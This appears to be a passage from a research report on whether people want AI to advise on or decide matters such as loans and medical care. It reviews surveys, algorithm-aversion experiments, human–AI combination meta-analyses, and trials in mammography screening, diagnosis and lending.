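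Another result suggests that the line between advising and deciding may not be what people care about most. When asked about various services, 39% of respondents completely or somewhat trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly in evaluating credit and loan applications "to help decide" on them, and 35% trusted them to use it responsibly in making the decisions. The gap is only four points, although the first description fits advisory AI and the second sounds like an automated decision.

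Respondents rated each service separately, so they may have paid little attention to a difference that is obvious in a direct choice like Sber's. Or they may distrust the lender, in which case giving its employee the final say would do little to reassure them. If distrust is the reason, customers would want protections they can use themselves, and many do. 77% thought consumers should have the right to opt out of AI decision-making on major financial matters, and only 7% disagreed. If an AI wrongly refused them a loan or charged them a fee, 48% would want a human to review the decision, and 47% would want a clear explanation of what went wrong.

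People want to know some of the same things about a decision whether AI or humans make it. Consumer Reports asked people what they would want to know if a lender refused them a loan, once with AI making the decision and once with humans making it. The most common answer both times was a list of all the factors and their weights, chosen by 63% when AI decided and 61% when humans did.

Sber's question about trust may have missed some of people's views. Consumer Reports let people choose several things that would raise their trust, rather than just one, and 51% chose independent audits (compared with 24% in the Sber poll), 53% the option to opt out and 50% a simple way to appeal. Another 18% said that nothing would raise their trust, an option Sber did not offer.

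Americans who had encountered automated lending were a little less hostile to it than the mortgage figure suggests. Sixteen percent of Americans said that, as far as they knew, they had been subject to an automated credit decision. Of these, 37% felt positive about it and 34% felt negative. Experience may have reassured them, but those who got the loan presumably remember the process more fondly than those who didn't. People who had recently used a chatbot were not markedly more comfortable with AI in financial situations than people who hadn't. In Russia, by contrast, experienced users were more open to AI in big financial decisions.

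Czech surveys about money had similar results, though financial companies paid for them. Novinky's *Umělé inteligenci v bankovnictví nevěří třetina Čechů* reports that 34% of 1,000 people polled for Raiffeisenbank distrusted AI in banking, down from 36% a year earlier. The share who felt safe with it rose from 17% to 24%. Novinky's *Většina Čechů by AI své peníze nesvěřila* reports that most Czech investors in an Ipsos survey for the investment platform Fondee didn't want to leave their investment decisions to AI. The same article notes that a growing number of Americans give AI agents their bank login details, and that some large banks now restrict the agents' access.

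### Health, and advice that people don't check

Americans expect the most from AI in medicine. Annenberg found in February and March 2026 that 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% a negative one. For each of the other 12 areas in its surveys, fewer than 30% expected a positive impact. In 2024 Pew figures that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces, 44% of the US public and 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over 20 years.

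Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI alone decide who gets priority for a medical procedure. People can hold this view and still have high hopes for AI in research, because choosing which patient goes first is partly a question of fairness, and reading scans well doesn't qualify a program to answer it. For the same reason, the Rutgers figure doesn't show how Americans feel about AI in diagnosis or treatment, which most Sber respondents probably had in mind.

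People can use AI's advice in ways that differ from what they tell pollsters about its proper role. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 1,501 US adults in May 2026 for the Washington AI Network. Morning Consult's president, Kyle Dropp, concluded that Americans already use AI for health, money and legal decisions although their trust "hasn't caught up to usage". Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) also reports that 58%, apparently of daily users rather than of all adults, had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. These people had the final say, and skipping the check was sensible if the advice was about a restaurant, but if it was about a drug dose, they would in effect have let AI decide.

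Advice can also steer people, a worry the Sber answers don't cover. In May 2026 the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis surveyed 1,103 people, some reached through random phone numbers and others through an online panel. It asked about seven risks of AI, including the manipulation of people's choices. *Τι πιστεύουν οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that between 61% and 80% of those who had heard of AI were very or extremely worried about each risk. A bank's chatbot that nudges customers towards the bank's own funds could justify the worry about manipulation, even though the customers make every decision.

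Some people prefer AI that acts in small matters. The consulting firm EY surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets, and 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *EY Survey* (2026). EY (2026) found that 36% would prefer AI to apply discounts automatically at the checkout rather than assist or recommend. EY calls this openness, but its commercial interest in AI gives it a reason to. Most respondents didn't choose the automatic version, even though a discount costs the shopper nothing.

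### How far countries differ

General attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, reported in Stanford University's annual AI Index, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% felt nervous about them. Southeast Asians were among the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries found a similar divide at work. In India, China and Nigeria, more than 80% regularly used AI in their jobs, and trust in it was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, only 40% to 48% trusted it. Online surveys like this one tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people in poorer countries, so the real divide may be narrower.

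The Index's charts for both surveys omit Russia, and neither result is about who should have the final say. Enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to views on that question, since Russians are keener on AI than Americans but, as VTsIOM concluded, draw similar limits in sensitive areas. Most people in both countries also want to know when AI is involved. Among Americans, 76% want companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, almost the same as the share of Russians who want AI labels.

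Russians may be more sceptical than Americans about AI making ethical decisions. YouGov (2026) found that 23% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make such decisions, while 6% of Russians thought it could already do so. But the questions differ, and someone might trust AI "a fair amount" without thinking it fully capable. Within Europe, Ipsos (2026) reports that 57% of Estonians and Finns think AI systems can work better than people, compared with 42% of Czechs. Estonians might still not let AI decide, since most people in the Russian poll about running a city refused even an AI that did the job better.

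Age differences in attitudes to AI also vary by country, so younger generations won't necessarily be more willing to let AI decide. Young Russians are more open than older Russians to AI in financial decisions, but in Annenberg's June and July survey, 47% of Americans under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI in 2026, young adults most of all.

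The surveys that ask most directly whether AI or a person should have the final say come from Russia, the United States and the Czech Republic. The last two are in the regions where people are least enthusiastic about AI, so Indonesia or China would be a harder test. If most people there also opposed letting AI decide on loans or treatment, the preference for human decisions would look close to universal.

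## How people react to machine advice and machine decisions in experiments

In experiments, people readily take advice from machines, and many will let a machine decide if they learn that it does the job much better than a human. Surveys can miss this because respondents have to imagine the machine. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a situation, such as one where a doctor chooses a treatment and one where a computer does. If the groups' reactions differ by more than chance would explain, what the researchers changed caused the difference.

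### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known evidence of algorithm aversion, from five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had gone on to do, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw the true results for 15 applicants next to the model's predictions, some saw them next to their own predictions, and some saw them next to both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

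The model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 22 percentiles compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it do better than they did. Confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants who saw their own, larger errors lost less than half as much confidence in themselves, and that drop could be due to chance.

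Four of the five studies varied what people saw. From their test results, the correlation between watching both forecasters and rejecting the model works out to 0.12 to 0.38, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect link. The effect was near the bottom of that range when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which the model made half as much error as they did. So the model's large advantage seems to have reduced the aversion without removing it.

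The same three researchers then found a way to get more people to use a model. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people predicted how high school students had scored in a maths test, and learned that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. Of those who could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% did. These people moved the predictions by 4.7 percentiles on average. In a later study, being able to adjust the predictions made people more likely to choose the model, but how much they could adjust them made no difference.

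Some of the Russians who want AI only to help might therefore settle for much less than the final say. That is convenient for a bank that wants customers to accept its software, but also a bit worrying, because the bank could win them over with a right to object that changes almost nothing.

### Giving more weight to a machine's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

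weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on the advice of other people. The effect size was 0.42, measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Similar experiments on pop charts (215 people) and romantic attraction (286 people) had the same result. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the result, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

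Both findings can be true because the participants were in different situations. Dietvorst's control groups, who hadn't seen any mistakes, also chose the model more often than the human. Watching the model err made people less willing to choose it. Dietvorst's participants also had to hand over the whole task, while Logg's only took advice and kept the final say. When Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose between forecasts, participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker if the alternative was their own forecast rather than a stranger's.

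National security experts who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. If doctors and loan officers are similar, they may ignore the AI advice they are given more often than patients and borrowers would like.

### "It doesn't know my case"

A common reason for wanting a human doctor is the belief that a machine treats everyone alike. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge tested this in ten experiments on diagnosis, screening and treatment, published in 2019. People preferred a human to an equally competent computer, and the researchers concluded that this was because people expect a machine to overlook whatever is unusual about the patient, which they call uniqueness neglect.

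The evidence for this is fairly strong because the resistance disappeared when the researchers removed its suspected cause. It disappeared when they described the AI's care as tailored to the patient, and also when the patient was somebody else. According to NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, it also disappeared when a physician provided additional input alongside the automated provider.

But the computer in these comparisons was only as good as the doctor. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020) reanalysed the data and found that participants clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. So patients may well care about being treated as individuals, but they seem willing to give up some of that for better results.

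Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, looked for the same pattern far beyond medicine. Their meta-analysis pools 442 effect sizes from 163 earlier studies with 82,078 participants. It sorts tasks by whether people think AI is more capable than humans and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. The table gives the average *d* for each combination, taken from the paper's supplement, after the researchers removed eight outliers. A positive number means people preferred AI.

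| | AI seen as more capable | AI not seen as more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment not needed | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personal treatment needed | −0.43 | −0.36 |

People preferred AI in only one of the four cells. Capability made a big difference for impersonal tasks but hardly any for personal ones. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses as examples where they favour humans. This would explain why Americans told Consumer Reports that they were comfortable with AI freezing a suspicious account but not with AI approving mortgages. Mortgage applicants want the bank to consider their personal circumstances, such as why they missed payments, which don't matter when a card number has been stolen.

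The bottom row seems to contradict the reanalysis of the medical experiments, where better performance did persuade patients. This is probably because Qin and colleagues compared people's general impressions of AI across 93 tasks and didn't tell anyone that a particular system had outperformed a particular doctor. Tasks also differ in many ways besides these two, so the table is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

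### Machines and moral choices

A second explanation is that people believe moral decisions need a mind that can think and feel. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports mostly online studies with about 240 Americans and Canadians each. Participants read that either a human or a machine would make a life-altering decision, and rated how acceptable that was on a five-point scale.

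For life-and-death decisions on the road, the human driver received an average rating of 4.33 and the computer program 2.80 (*d* = 1.60). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one judging the human would give the higher rating nearly nine times in ten. The difference was just as big for parole decisions (*d* = 1.61).

These people might have expected the machine to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray specified the outcome in other studies. In the scenario, a child is likely to be paralysed after a car accident, an operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants found the computer's role less acceptable than the doctor's both when the child died (*d* = 0.79) and when he recovered fully (*d* = 0.62). But the gap was much smaller than for driving or parole,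 so expectations about the outcome may partly explain people's objections to machines deciding.

Participants also rated how well the human or machine could think and feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in most of the studies. But the ratings may not explain the aversion, because people who dislike the idea of a machine deciding may rate its mind lower for that reason. When Bigman and Gray tried to change the perceived mind by giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions, acceptance hardly changed (2.43 against 2.29 with a flat voice). They suspect that people found an emotional computer creepy, which cancelled any benefit. The aversion to machines making moral decisions is well established, but its explanation is less certain.

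They also tested advisory AI, with 100 participants and the same operation. Ninety-six wanted the doctor to make the decision, 64 of them after hearing HealthComp's recommendation and 32 without it. The other four wanted HealthComp to decide. Bigman and Gray treat this small study as tentative, but its results agree well with the surveys.

People can resist moral advice from AI too. Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people on AI systems that advise on ethical dilemmas. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that the participants were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which accepts harm to one person for a greater total benefit. They also expected AI to reason this way more than humans do. A hospital program that recommends who gets the last intensive care bed could therefore face distrust even if a doctor makes every decision.

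### Who takes the blame

VTsIOM's Oleg Mavrin said that AI can't bear responsibility for its decisions. This may be the most natural objection to a machine that refuses a loan or picks the wrong drug, but it has little experimental support.

The closest experiment is a Russian one, *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (2025), by Zernova and Rodionova of the Higher School of Economics. They gave 1,103 people online short invented stories about operations involving two countries. The stories varied the countries' relationship, the type of operation and who or what carried it out. Participants judged how much responsibility and agency (roughly, the capacity to act on one's own) the actor had.

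Humans got the highest ratings on both, as one would expect if people look for a person to hold responsible. But participants also gave AI-equipped drones more responsibility than remotely piloted ones. They apparently thought an autonomous machine could carry some blame. With a piloted drone, they may have blamed the pilot instead.

None of this establishes that Russians reject machine decisions because nobody would be held responsible for them. Participants judged responsibility, not whether they would accept the decision, and findings about a military drone may not apply to a bank. A more direct test would describe the same automated loan refusal to two groups and tell only one of them that the bank must compensate customers for its software's mistakes. If that group accepted the refusal much more readily, the lack of responsibility would be a cause of the objection.

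### Does better performance win people over?

People are usually more willing to let a machine decide if they can see that it is clearly better. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 201 people chose whether the doctor or the computer, HealthComp, should decide about the child's operation. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer, compared with 72% when the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%.

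That is hard to reconcile with the Sber survey, in which only 2% would let AI decide after a reliability check. The results differ partly because the experiment offered no middle option. Many of the 72% would probably have preferred a doctor who listens to HealthComp. Participants could also see that choosing the human meant 20 more failures per hundred operations, while a "reliability check" could mean only that the AI isn't dangerous. In the Kino Mail poll about running a city, 77% refused an AI that did the job better, but they weren't told how much better.

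The comparison between human and machine has to be easy to see. Bigman and Gray found that expertise no longer reduced the aversion when participants judged only the doctor or only the computer. Dietvorst's participants saw both forecasters, but case by case, and even the better one was visibly wrong most of the time. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which people learned a forecaster's previous error, and the aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger.

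People's preferences also differ a good deal. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a variety of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their preference. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that, in a range of realistic scenarios, consumers preferred to have an algorithm make decisions about them, especially if it had a practical advantage.

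Averaged over many experiments, the aversion to AI is small. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from 119,358 people and found an average *d* of −0.15. At that size, a random person judging the human would be more favourable than a random person judging the AI about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. But the average covers tasks as different as song forecasts and surgery. AI that acts by itself scored 0.335 lower than AI that only advises, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. This is the best experimental support for the Sber survey's distinction between advising and deciding, and it suggests that the distinction matters to people but that they don't treat it as an absolute rule.

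The aversion also seems to be fading. Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. At that rate, the average gap would close in seven or eight years. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average of −0.21 across 440 effect sizes, but close to zero in the most recent years. The gap was also smaller in more realistic studies. But such averages depend on which studies are included. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots and other AI with a body, while Qin and colleagues found that people liked physical robots better than invisible algorithms.

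Most of these experiments used statistical formulas or imaginary computers, not today's language models. The articles in Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. A chatbot that asks about a patient's symptoms and remembers the answers might seem much more attentive to individual cases than HealthComp did, which would weaken one of the main reasons for refusing it. But users see a chatbot's mistakes every week, and Dietvorst's experiments suggest that they could lose more trust in it than in a person who made the same mistakes.

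### Specialists, explanations and checks

When Sber asked what would raise trust in AI, the most popular answer was access to a live specialist. Experiments support this, at least if the specialist takes part in the decision. Input from a doctor removed the resistance in Longoni's medical experiments, and most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a doctor to decide with the computer's advice. It's less clear that a helpline would do the same for an automated decision. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* gives some reason to think so, because a little control was enough there. But its participants could change the forecasts themselves and didn't have to persuade an employee.

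Having users do more of the work doesn't seem to make AI more acceptable. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the difference in acceptance between AI that needed a lot of user involvement and AI that needed little was 0.048, well within what chance could produce.

Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing people how an AI reaches its results, although a quarter of Sber's respondents put explanations first. The estimated effect was negative (−0.255), but it rests on only seven effect sizes and could easily be chance. The estimate for telling people which data the AI uses was slightly more promising (0.143, just short of the usual threshold for significance).

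There is still good reason to expect explanations to matter in medicine. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants resisted medical AI partly because they saw it as a black box, and partly because they thought they understood how doctors decide much better than they really did. An explanation might therefore make AI more acceptable by making patients feel that they understand it too.

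That feeling could make people more likely to follow advice without making them better at judging it. Suppose the software recommends refusing a loan and adds "income too low for this sum". A careful officer checks the income and finds the typing error. Another thinks the reason sounds sensible and clicks "refuse" faster than before. Both might say that the explanation raised their trust, and researchers can't tell them apart by measuring only acceptance. They have to attach explanations to both right and wrong recommendations, then check whether people accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, which would mean the explanations help them judge, or more of both, which would mean the explanations only persuade.

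Independent checks look better, although the evidence is indirect. Of the features Li and colleagues examined, being seen as more capable than humans raised acceptance most (by 0.475), and published test results are an obvious way to demonstrate that. But participants in experiments get their accuracy figures from a researcher who isn't selling the system. A bank's customers would have to trust whoever did the checking, and they might reasonably doubt an auditor the bank had chosen and paid.

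## Whether a human final say improves the outcome

A person with AI advice and the final say usually does better than the same person without AI. But when the AI is more accurate than the person, it usually does better alone than the two do together. The evidence from lending is more favorable to human judgment than the evidence from medicine, probably because loan officers can find out things about an applicant that aren't in the software's data.

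### When overruling the AI pays off

Suppose an AI recommends whether to grant each loan and is right in 90% of cases. A loan officer has the final say. She wrongly overrules the AI in 10% of the cases where it is right, and she corrects 40% of its errors. The share of correct decisions is then

90% × 0.90 + 10% × 0.40 = 81% + 4% = 85%

The bank would have done better without her. If she wrongly overruled only 2% of the right recommendations and still corrected 40% of the errors, the result would be

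90% × 0.98 + 10% × 0.40 = 88.2% + 4% = 92.2%

and she would be improving on the AI.

More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of its right recommendations that the person wrongly overrules, and *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects. The final accuracy is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* only if

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

An AI that is 90% accurate makes nine right recommendations for every wrong one. A human final say therefore improves the outcome only if the share of wrong recommendations the human corrects is more than nine times the share of right ones the human overrides. The officer, who corrects 40% of the errors, meets that condition when overriding 2% of the right recommendations, because 40% is twenty times 2%, but not when overriding 10%, because 40% is only four times 10%.

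A ratio of 2.4 would be enough with an AI that is right 70% of the time, but the ratio would have to exceed 99 with one that is right 99% of the time. An officer who improves on a mediocre model's results could therefore worsen an excellent model's results by behaving in the same way.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed cancer matters more than a needless follow-up test, a doctor could lower overall accuracy and still leave patients better off.

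### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the evidence is mostly about advisory AI.

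The combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, measured by Hedges' *g*, which reads much like Cohen's *d*, but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Combinations also did worse than the better party on tasks that involved choosing between set options, such as whether to grant a loan (−0.27). They did slightly better on tasks such as writing or making images (0.19), though that could be chance.

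Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI was more accurate without them. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula above, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

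Comparing the combination with the better of the human or AI alone is a little harsh. Researchers learn which was better only after the experiment, and luck may have contributed to its result, while a hospital or bank has to choose in advance. But this is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, here by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the two alone. The margins of error for 0.35 and the earlier 0.23 overlap, so combinations haven't clearly got worse, but they haven't got better either, even though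 the models have improved greatly.

The evidence on dividing up the work has changed. In 2024, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few to learn much from. In the new analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations that divided the work did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Among Sber's respondents, 13% chose a similar arrangement, with simple tasks going to AI and hard ones to people. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding is only a correlation, though, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Their automated method is also new, and they checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

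### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest medical evidence for combining people and AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

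With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026). The trial's final results, published in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), ease the concern that they might be finding more harmless cancers and missing dangerous ones. The trial counted interval cancers, which screening missed and which were found before the next screening or within two years.

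| Outcome | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. But the researchers had decided beforehand that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the rate, and they ruled out any increase above 18%. They didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

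This comes close to what most Sber respondents wanted, since radiologists still judged the scans. But the AI decided how many radiologists read each scan, which presumably accounted for much of the saved work. A woman whose scan went to only one radiologist was therefore subject to an automated decision, though a minor one.

Nobody in the trial had her scan read by AI alone, so the trial shows that radiologists do at least as well with AI as without it, but not what they add to the AI. England launched an even bigger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

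Sánchez describes a trial of AI doing one narrow task without a specialist, which was checking 900 diabetic patients for eye damage. The program caught 87.2% of the patients with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, meeting the targets agreed with the American regulator.

### Doctors with language models

Several trials have compared doctors alone, doctors with a language model and the model alone. In one by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used similar cases, but their version of GPT-4 compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases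 to doctors, mostly kidney specialists, and showed half the group suggestions from GPT-5. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI that cited its sources.

| Trial | Doctors | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
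| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. The AI alone came out ahead in every row, although its lead in Everett's trial could be due to chance. The 88% in the last row is calculated from the study's counts and is not a published result.

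In those counts, the AI was right in 644 of 736 answers, and the doctors ended up wrong in 67 of these, or about 10%. Of the 92 answers that the AI got wrong, the doctors got 31 right, or 34%. These rates are close to those of the loan officer who wrongly overruled 10% and corrected 40%. To improve on an AI that is right 87.5% of the time, the doctors had to correct its wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which they got its right answers wrong. Their rate was a little over three times as high.

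In the kidney trial, the main problem was that doctors didn't take good advice. There were 178 answers where the doctor started out wrong and GPT-5 was right, and the doctors corrected only 85 of them. By contrast, just one of 69 answers that started out right became wrong after a bad suggestion. (The 69 probably include cases where the AI agreed with the doctor, so the doctors may have been less good at resisting bad advice than this suggests.)

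Radiologists can also be reluctant to rely on AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on one measure, but its help didn't improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

These written cases are not enough to conclude that AI should diagnose patients by itself, because somebody had already chosen the relevant facts, and the doctor and the AI mostly had the same ones. In a clinic, a doctor can ask another question or notice that the patient is short of breath. A doctor who knows more about the patient than the AI does has a much better chance of correcting it. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 are no longer the best models, and a stronger model is harder to improve on.

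Evidence from real patients is scarcer. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of family doctors. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and staff, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but this could be due to chance. The AI did improve notes and treatment plans.

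Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92% of its advice as safe or mostly safe. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts judged that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it weren't justified. So the officers mostly used their final say badly, unless they knew things about their patients that the experts couldn't see.

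### Loan officers who can overrule a score

Algorithms tend to do better than people when each does the same lending job separately. In a randomised experiment with car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by humans. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

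People seem to do better when they work with the algorithm's output. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment with 428 firms that gave customers credit based on a machine-generated score, and let some of the firms adjust the score. On average, firms with more freedom to adjust it reduced their credit risk more.

The most detailed evidence comes from a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI decided every application. Then the company brought people back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

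Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with what the AI's terms would have earned. On average, the officers added to the profit. They added more when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether relatives would help the borrower or what had led to a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest hours.

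That is good evidence that a human final say can improve the outcome, but the comparison covers only approved loans. Nobody knows how the loans that officers refused would have turned out. If officers turned away many good borrowers whom the AI would have accepted, the true benefit would be smaller.

The results of another field experiment fit the arithmetic. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University explains that loan evaluators and an algorithm together did better than either alone. The improvement came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind a recommendation didn't disagree much more often, but they chose better when to disagree because they could spot contradictory factors. As a result, they refused fewer good borrowers without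 approving significantly more bad ones.

A better outcome for the lender isn't always better for the customer. *Second Opinions* uses data from the American company LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for checks by a person. The reviewers raised interest rates, even for borrowers who looked identical on paper, and the increases helped predict who would default. This made the pricing more accurate, but higher rates may not be what people expect when they hope for a sympathetic human at the bank.

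The results probably differ from those in medicine because the Chinese loan officers spoke to the applicant and could learn something that none of the 20,000 variables captured, while doctors in most of the trials read the same text as the AI. If that is right, a final say is much more useful at a bank that lets its staff talk to applicants than at one that only shows them the score.

### How often professionals follow bad advice

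Researchers measure over-reliance by taking the cases where the person started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, and counting how often the person switched. In the skin disease study, doctors switched in 17 of 48 such cases (35%). They were about as likely to make the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right (61 of 171, or 36%). Because they had far more chances to make that mistake, it led to many more wrong answers.

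The doctors also rated whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. Citations also helped doctors accept good advice, so removing them wouldn't clearly improve the outcome.

In many studies, the person sees the AI's suggestion from the start, so there is no earlier answer to compare, and the researchers need a group that doesn't see it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for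 doctors who couldn't see it. Only that 17-point gap could be over-reliance, and even that could be chance. Overall, the doctors were more accurate with the AI (75%) than without it (62%).

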